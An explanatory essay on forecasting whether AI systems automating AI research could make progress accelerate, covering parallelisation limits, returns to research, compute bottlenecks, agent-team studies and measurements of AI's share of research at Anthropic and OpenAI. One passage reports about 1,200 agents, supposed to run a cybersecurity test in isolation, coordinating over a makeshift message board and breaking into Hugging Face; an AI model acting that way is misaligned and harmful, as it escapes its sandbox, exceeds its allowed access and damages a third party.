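In AI research, one cause of the ceiling is the serial depth of experiments. A model learns in many small steps, each adjusting the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening a single long run eventually requires technical advances such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the problem, though they don't know how far either can go. Developers can keep improving an existing model after its initial training, or they can train more efficiently, so that a model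 reaches a given level of ability with less computation.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord also considers it particularly likely that each round of AI systems improving their successors has a minimum length. Some rounds could be very short, such as when a model redesigns its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools, without any new training. But Ord thinks repeating such rounds is very unlikely to produce runaway progress if the model itself stays the same.

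A company can't avoid serial steps by using enough chips to try every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would require a device far larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide what to try next.

The other cause is the need to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams, in which AI agents work together on a project, as an example of technology that raises this limit. He claims only that forecasts need to estimate the limits, not that they will prevent or even delay runaway progress.

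### What happens in large scientific fields

If λ is well below 1, very large scientific fields should advance less with each additional researcher. Johan Chu and James Evans studied a related question in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). They compared how citations were distributed in years when a field published few papers and years when it published many, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

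In large fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already well known, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to ever reach that list. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers can't assess them all, so they fall back on work that everyone recognises. Good new ideas may then each get too little attention to spread far.

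This is evidence about attention, not directly about the speed of discovery. The list of most-cited papers may also change less in an older field because the field has settled on reliable methods. Fields tend to grow as they age, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of discovery. The study therefore supports the idea of crowding but doesn't estimate λ. Crowding might be less of a problem for an AI system that can read every new paper, although the system would still have to judge which papers matter.

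### What happens when AI agents work in teams

Experiments with AI agents can control conditions that historical studies can't. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without checking them. The other kinds had a central coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

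| Task | Change in success rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 to +81 per cent |
| Finding information on the web | −35 to +9 per cent |
| Common office tasks | −11 to +6 per cent |
| Fixing faults in software | −15 to −2 per cent |
| Command-line tasks | +2 per cent without communication, −19 per cent with a coordinator |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70 to −39 per cent |

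Financial analysis divides well because agents can search company filings, news and other sources at the same time. With a central coordinator, the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Planning in Minecraft divides badly. To build one type of wall, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the other two agents used up part of the budget on messages.

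Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Agents reduced the damage from mistakes by checking each other's work. On a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, agents without checks scored 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents 4.4. These scores are easy to mistake for failure rates, but the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

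The results show that how a task divides can matter more than the number of agents, but they can't be used to estimate λ. λ describes what happens when total research effort grows, whereas Kim and colleagues split a fixed budget among the agents, so a larger team had less computing power per agent. They also measured success rather than time, and used only 20 tasks from each of the software and command-line benchmarks. Their statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it predicted the best team structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing.

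*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) comes closer to the question by varying the number of agents. It found that agents' results per token did not change in proportion to team size. Without structured communication, coordination overhead grew with the number of agents, and structured coordination helped control it. This fits Trammell's idea that better methods can raise the number of useful agents, but the study measured efficiency per token, not the speed of research.

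Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period and note the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination work. Then they would improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

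The aim is to separate diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. All groups would start with the same code, but a larger group would use up the easy improvements sooner. One way to account for this is to compare how long the groups take to reach the same result. If 100 times as many agents reach it ten times as fast, λ is 0.5 over that range.

The paper behind Trammell's report also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently of each other, researchers could have found them at the same time. If many are useful only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. Neither method would settle the question for leading models. Experiments on a small model finish far sooner than a three-month training run, so the results might make AI research look more parallel than it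 is.

### Copies of the same researcher

Estimates of λ from human research may be too low for AI, partly because growing human fields have to hire and train people. If a field hires its best candidates first, the average ability of its researchers falls as it expands. More demand for scientists also raises their pay, so twice the spending buys less than twice as much work. Both effects can be mistaken for researchers getting in each other's way. Copies of an AI model are equally able, and adding more of them doesn't raise salaries.

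Copies of an AI are also easier to coordinate than human researchers. Trammell notes that they can start with the same knowledge, without years of education or training, and can share code, experiment records and results. They are unlikely to leave a company to start a competitor. He expects replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together productively, but even a very large jump would not remove the ceiling.

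Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation, worked together over a makeshift message board in July 2026. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident suggests that large groups of agents can organise themselves without a purpose-built system, but it doesn't show how much faster they work than a smaller group.

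The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

The benefit of extra copies can run out quickly when their errors are correlated. Suppose many copies estimate how promising an experiment is, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard result in statistics, the average of 100 copies' estimates is then only as accurate as the average of about nine independent estimates, and adding more copies can never make it more accurate than the average of ten. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial share.

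This limit applies when copies judge the same question and matters much less when they run different experiments. But someone has to choose the experiments, and a shared blind spot could lead millions of copies to pursue the wrong ones. AI teams are much less intellectually diverse than human teams today, but Trammell expects that further training of individual copies could eventually make them more diverse.

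Chan and colleagues point out that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a more capable model could help in a way that more copies of the old one could not.

### Does faster thinking count as more researchers?

An AI system can also speed up research by thinking faster, but λ is a poor way to estimate that effect. If every researcher thought twice as fast, even reasoning that must be done in sequence would take half as long, and there would be no extra people to duplicate work or coordinate. Likewise, if writing code takes up half of each research cycle and AI does it almost instantly, the same researchers complete about twice as many cycles. Treating this in the formula as a doubling of researchers would give a speed-up of only 1.4 at λ = 0.5.

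Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at human speed or 1,000 at ten times human speed. At λ = 0.5, the 10,000 slower AI researchers would make progress 100 times as fast as one researcher at human speed, while the 1,000 faster ones would make progress 10 × 1,000^0.5, or about 316, times as fast. The advantage of fewer, faster AI researchers grows as λ falls, so a low λ limits AI research less than it would limit human research.

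The calculation favours the fast copies because it assumes that the same chips can generate as much text at high speed as at low speed, which they usually can't. It also assumes that every part of research speeds up along with the thinking. If 30 per cent of a research cycle is spent waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole cycle only 2.7 times as fast, and even instant thinking would make it only 3.3 times as fast.

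Better judgement could reduce this waiting. Some forecasters call skill at choosing which experiments to run "research taste", and Trammell expects AI systems to improve at it much more quickly than people do. If a system with better taste needs five rounds of month-long experiments instead of ten, the project takes half as long.

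## When would more researchers make progress accelerate?

Replacing a company's 2,000 researchers with the equivalent of 20 million would speed up its research, but would not by itself make it keep accelerating. If a car goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and stays there, a graph of its distance over time gets steeper but is still a straight line. Research keeps accelerating only if the effort behind it keeps growing fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further discoveries.

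### Fixed, growing and self-expanding effort

Most forecasts rely on Charles Jones's growth model. In a common form, it is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency (how much work AI systems can do on a given set of chips), E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. As before, λ is the parallelisation exponent and β is the difficulty exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β. More effort raises this rate, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β because the easier improvements are gone. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, effort must quadruple each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant.

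Suppose first that effort is fixed. If β is 1, the term A^(1−β) equals 1 and A rises by the same amount every year. At λ = 0.5, a one-off hundredfold increase in researchers makes A rise ten times as fast, but growth stays linear. For other values of β, growth is not linear. For example, A grows with the square of time if β is 0.5, and with the square root of time if β is 2.

If effort instead grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a research workforce that doubles every year makes A double every two years. A sudden hundredfold increase in the workforce on top of this trend would speed up growth only temporarily. The growth rate would return to λn/β, leaving A ten times higher than it would otherwise have been.

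Automation could tie effort to A itself. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. With E proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words whether the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

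| r | Example | First four doublings, in months | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Quadratic |
| 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Superexponential, infinite after 41 months |

Real software would reach some physical limit before the 41 months were over. The pace also depends on λ, even when r is the same. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the one before instead of 71 per cent, and the curve takes 75 months to reach infinity.

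Charts of AI capability may hide these differences. Epoch AI's index rises with the logarithm of computing power. Suppose that each doubling of A similarly adds 5 points to such an index. Exponential growth in A then appears as a straight line, rising 5 points a year if A doubles annually. The index flattens if r is 0.5 and bends upwards if r is 2. A straight line on the index is compatible with AI systems improving themselves exponentially. François Chollet's impression that science advances linearly could also fit a model in which technology grows exponentially, if his impression follows the logarithm of technology.

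Automation would probably make the line steeper at first, whatever the value of r, because research effort would jump. To tell whether progress was accelerating, researchers would have to see whether the line kept getting steeper after that jump.

### How high are the returns to research?

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Its example is an AI system that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double its own efficiency, after which two copies fit on the same chips. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress stays at a constant rate if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the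 last, because there are also twice as many copies to write them.

Since r is the ratio of the two growth rates when software and effort both grow steadily, historical data can provide an estimate before any AI system does all the research. Forethought collected central estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
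| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought is particularly cautious about it. The vision estimate is more relevant, but it uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. It also measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

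Forethought started from these data, made two upward adjustments, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. Each adjustment was up to a factor of two. The first covers methods that improve a model after its initial training or make it think faster, and the second covers new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both runaway growth and a slowdown.

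Even a slowdown could begin with very fast progress. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the curve reaches infinity in less than three months. However, r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be close to human ability.

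### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI systems that do research need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. If the number of chips is fixed, adding more of these researchers may only make the wait for chips longer. Some past gains may also have been possible only because models kept growing, since researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, models would stop reaching new scales.

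The size of this effect could determine whether more researchers would make progress accelerate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain, or roughly 9 per cent a year, was independent of scale, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Research staff at the leading companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. If the other gains disappeared on fixed hardware, r would be only about 0.1. This is closer to a worst case than to an estimate, because the two growth rates cover different years and the efficiency figure leaves out improvements made after initial training.

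Forethought gives several reasons why experiments might limit progress less. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it once the result was clear, and focus on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools.

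Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that labour and experimental computing power matter equally at first, and that labour then increases a thousandfold while the computing power stays the same:

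| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort | Maximum with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | Unlimited |
| 2 | 266-fold | Unlimited |

Tadepalli, citing Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, reports estimates ranging from fixed proportions, where extra researchers add nothing without more hardware, to easy substitution, where researchers can readily replace hardware. The historical data therefore cannot yet show whether a huge AI workforce on fixed hardware would achieve much more than a small one.

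Whether more researchers would make progress accelerate depends largely on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of today's size, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so experiments keep pace with the workforce. But if experiments must be as large as the newest models, efficiency gains go into making them larger, and the number of experiments stays the same. With an elasticity below 1, research effort then stops growing, and progress follows the fixed-effort version of the equation.

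Training time could also slow the loop. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. If each later run also took a third as long as the one before it, all the runs together would take three months.

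That reasoning fails if training runs have a minimum length, which Toby Ord thinks is likely. If each round of improvement takes at least a week and raises A at most tenfold, growth cannot be faster than exponential, although tenfold a week would still be extremely fast.

### What if coordination cannot keep up?

The equation with E proportional to A also assumes that every additional AI researcher can do useful work. In Trammell's model, this is true only up to the ceiling set by parallelisation technology.

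Trammell distinguishes three possibilities for how that ceiling rises. If the tools for coordinating research improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, they do not limit research, and the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

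The ceiling can make a large difference in the equation. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, so research would accelerate if coordination were no problem. Each doubling of A makes a further improvement of the same percentage about 1.4 times as hard, so growth speeds up only if useful effort rises by a larger factor.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of A | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
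|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 0.71 times | Explosion at the usual pace |
| 1.7-fold | 0.84 times | Slower explosion |
| 1.4-fold | The same | Exponential growth |
| 1.2-fold | 1.19 times | Growth slows down |

The last row is not one of Trammell's three possibilities, but it follows from the same reasoning. All four rows have an r of 2, so a forecaster who knew only r would predict an explosion in each.

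Historical estimates can still help rule out an explosion. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model does not produce an explosion with fixed inputs either. If algorithms have improved faster, an explosion is possible, but predicting whether it will happen also requires knowing how readily research can improve the tools for coordination, which no one has measured.

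### Tasks that AI cannot do

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* uses a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain what happens if AI does only part of it. In this model, invention consists of many tasks, all of them essential.

In Clancy's simplified version, each step forward takes inventors twice as much work as the last. If people do all the inventing and the population grows by 0.7 per cent a year, the number of inventors doubles every century, so there is one step per century. If robots do everything and each step makes it possible to build ten times as many robots, the steps take 100 years, then 20, then 4, and progress keeps accelerating.

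Now suppose machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the people who did them move to other tasks. The workforce for each task that still needs humans grows by 3 per cent a year, 0.7 from population growth and 2.3 from people who have changed tasks. It doubles every 23 years, so there is a step every 23 years. After a century people do only 10 per cent of the original tasks, but progress is no faster than at the start, because each step still depends on the human tasks, even though the machines finish theirs sooner and sooner.

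In this model, growth depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, not on how many they already do. Once machines do every task, growth goes from steady to accelerating. Clancy says the crucial assumption is that every task is essential. If AI systems could make up for fewer experiments with more data analysis, for example, progress could accelerate even though they could not run the experiments.

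Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* calculates how large the one-off gains from partial automation could be. His main example uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, close to an estimate for the median scientific field. Equipment and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those non-labour tasks, because the rest depended on microscopes, buildings and the like, research would go 44 per cent faster.

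The limit on research speed rises as machines take over more human tasks. Infinitely productive machines could make research 4 times as fast if they also took over a quarter of human research tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 per cent. For a tenfold speed-up, they would need to take over slightly more than half. Jones notes that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take his lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. The limits he calculates would be far less restrictive in mathematics or software design, where thinking makes up most of the work.

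In Clancy's model, machines take over a constant 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. In Tadepalli's model, that rate depends on how fast AI improves, so automation itself can accelerate. This can lead to runaway growth even though people always keep some of the tasks.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the standard equation lets enough mediocre researchers replace an outstanding one. His model instead separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it gets done with a given amount of computing power. (Doing a task better counts as greater efficiency, which is not how people usually use the word.)

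An explosion on fixed hardware requires both efficiency and capability to have returns above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, but the tasks left to humans still limit progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by combining four measures of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. By these measures, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86, so the estimated return is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. For capability returns, he used the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023 and attributed 46 per cent of it to software. He calculated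 from the spread of human completion times on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 per cent |

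The 49 per cent figure is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both returns exceeded 1. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. If efficiency grew only about 6 per cent more slowly than in his central estimate, its returns would fall to 1. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

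The capability estimate also depends on how METR spread its tasks over different lengths, which may not match the work of an AI company. But this probably doesn't change the conclusion, because capability returns are still about 1.4 at the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the effect of task length, with the other inputs at their central values.

A larger problem is that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If AI labour cannot replace computing power, returns above 1 on both measures would not be enough to make progress accelerate. On the other hand, the model may underestimate the effect of AI systems that are much better than people at choosing research directions, because it treats this skill only as greater efficiency on one task.

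### If AI labour keeps growing anyway

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that technological progress could become much faster even if r does not exceed 1, because it does not assume that hardware is fixed. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these could increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

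This has little effect as long as AI contributes only a small part of research. Suppose that AI effort starts at 1 per cent of human effort and grows fivefold a year, the authors' conservative rate for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth in total effort over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 8 per cent |
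| 2 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 22 per cent |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 78 per cent |
| 4 | 1.17 | 6.25 | 212 per cent |
| 5 | 1.22 | 31.25 | 338 per cent |

Total effort grows superexponentially for several years, although both of its parts grow at constant rates. Its growth rate then levels off at 400 per cent a year, the rate of the AI part. Technology would similarly move from slow exponential growth to much faster exponential growth.

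MacAskill and Moorhouse use values of λ and β for the whole economy that give an r of only about 0.3. The acceleration in their model therefore comes from the rapid growth of AI labour, not from earlier results speeding up later research. If research effort grows fivefold a year, technology's growth rate eventually reaches λn/β, or about 65 per cent a year, compared with 1.25 per cent now. Allowing for the time it takes to reach that rate, they calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold in ten years, which would take more than three centuries at the present pace.

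The forecast depends on AI labour continuing to grow after AI matches human researchers. The growth rates behind it are also linked, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if better algorithms stopped making their models more useful. However, the forecast has a wide margin, since a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow roughly a thousandfold, and the conservative scenario has it growing ten-million-fold.

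The main objection is that thinking is only one part of research. Drug trials take time, laboratories need equipment, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in technology as a whole is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Where experiments are scarce, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best ones and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and high returns would attract investment in laboratories and robots.

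They allow for these obstacles by assuming that a century of progress needs ten times as much additional research effort, or 10,000-fold growth in all. They calculate that if labour accounts for 70 per cent of research inputs and physical inputs stay fixed, AI labour must grow about 43 per cent faster to sustain the same rate of progress. But that calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. At the 0.5 in Jones's main example, fixed physical inputs limit research output no matter how much thinking is added.

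Research steps that must happen in sequence could also remove most of the margin. MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting Trammell, give a formula in a footnote for a workforce that runs out of easily divided tasks. Under this formula, the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ten million times as many researchers would raise growth from 1.5 per cent a year to about 20 per cent, only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up they need. That figure ignores the growing difficulty of discovery, and they accept that with this formula their case "no longer seems clear".

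## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does a large share of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has handed all of its AI research to AI systems, so nobody can yet observe what full automation would do. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, and a single doubling of speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

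### How much of the work AI does

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

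Similar claims have been premature before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this had not happened by the deadline, even at Anthropic.

The share of code says little about who decided what to write. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

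| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involvement |

Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

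Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. For example, a newer model might rate the same work more generously than an older one.

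Two measurements also can't determine the shape of a growth curve. If the share was 1 per cent in February, a straight line through the two points reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 90 per cent near the end of 2027. A logistic curve through them reaches 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent by February 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that is closer to the straight line. It has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

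OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

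By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a day of agent work contributed as much as a day of human work, total research effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone, and with a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, research would go about twice as fast. But running time is a poor measure of an agent's contribution. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the text they produced.

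The same problem applies to the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Some may have been doing a researcher's job and others watching a training run for errors.

### From more code to more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output if each line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

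A simplified version of the calculation shows why the result is hard to avoid under those assumptions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and now divide it in whatever way produces the most research. The gain then depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in coding speed needed to explain 8 times the code | Gain in research output |
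|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 270-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

If coding and other research work are poor substitutes for each other, researchers would merge eight times as much code only if coding took almost no time. They could then spend nearly all their time on the other work and get twice as much of it done. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if every unit of research needed a fixed amount of code, code output could at most double. The observed eightfold rise would then be impossible without other changes.

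The estimate's weak point is its assumption that each line of code is worth as much as before. If eight lines now do the work that four used to do, the gain in research output falls to about twofold. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude also does some work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to that job, so the fixes did not save it four years of salary.

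Staff surveys provide a second estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In its own survey, METR (2026) instead asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in March 2025 and a twofold increase in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, probably because they remembered earlier studies in which developers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found tentative signs that the highest estimates were too high.

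Anthropic used a survey of this kind in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research might speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

By autumn, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

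A 12-fold gain per person is difficult to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast. If both figures were right and AI caused all of the speed-up, each doubling of output per person would make progress only about 21 per cent faster. Employees may be overestimating their gains, or counting tasks that contribute little to the next model. Or the gains may be real, and something other than researchers' output may now limit progress.

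A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The Decoder describes one that would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. AI companies would have to ask some of their best-paid employees to work without their main tool for weeks.

### Where the extra output gets stuck

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up research if the percentages in Anthropic's index were shares of working time. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the 64 per cent or so on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. So the effect of AI depends more on how much it speeds up collaborative work than on how much work it leads.

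Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck in human review, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company responded with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Amodei named design quality and security review as the parts of software work that are now slow, according to InfoQ (2026), and computers cannot easily verify either.

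Studies outside the AI companies have found a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, but they probably would have risen correspondingly if the extra code had been as useful as the old code.

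Judgement seems to be the scarcest skill in research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the study suggests that AI is better at engineering than at the judgement that makes a result worthwhile.

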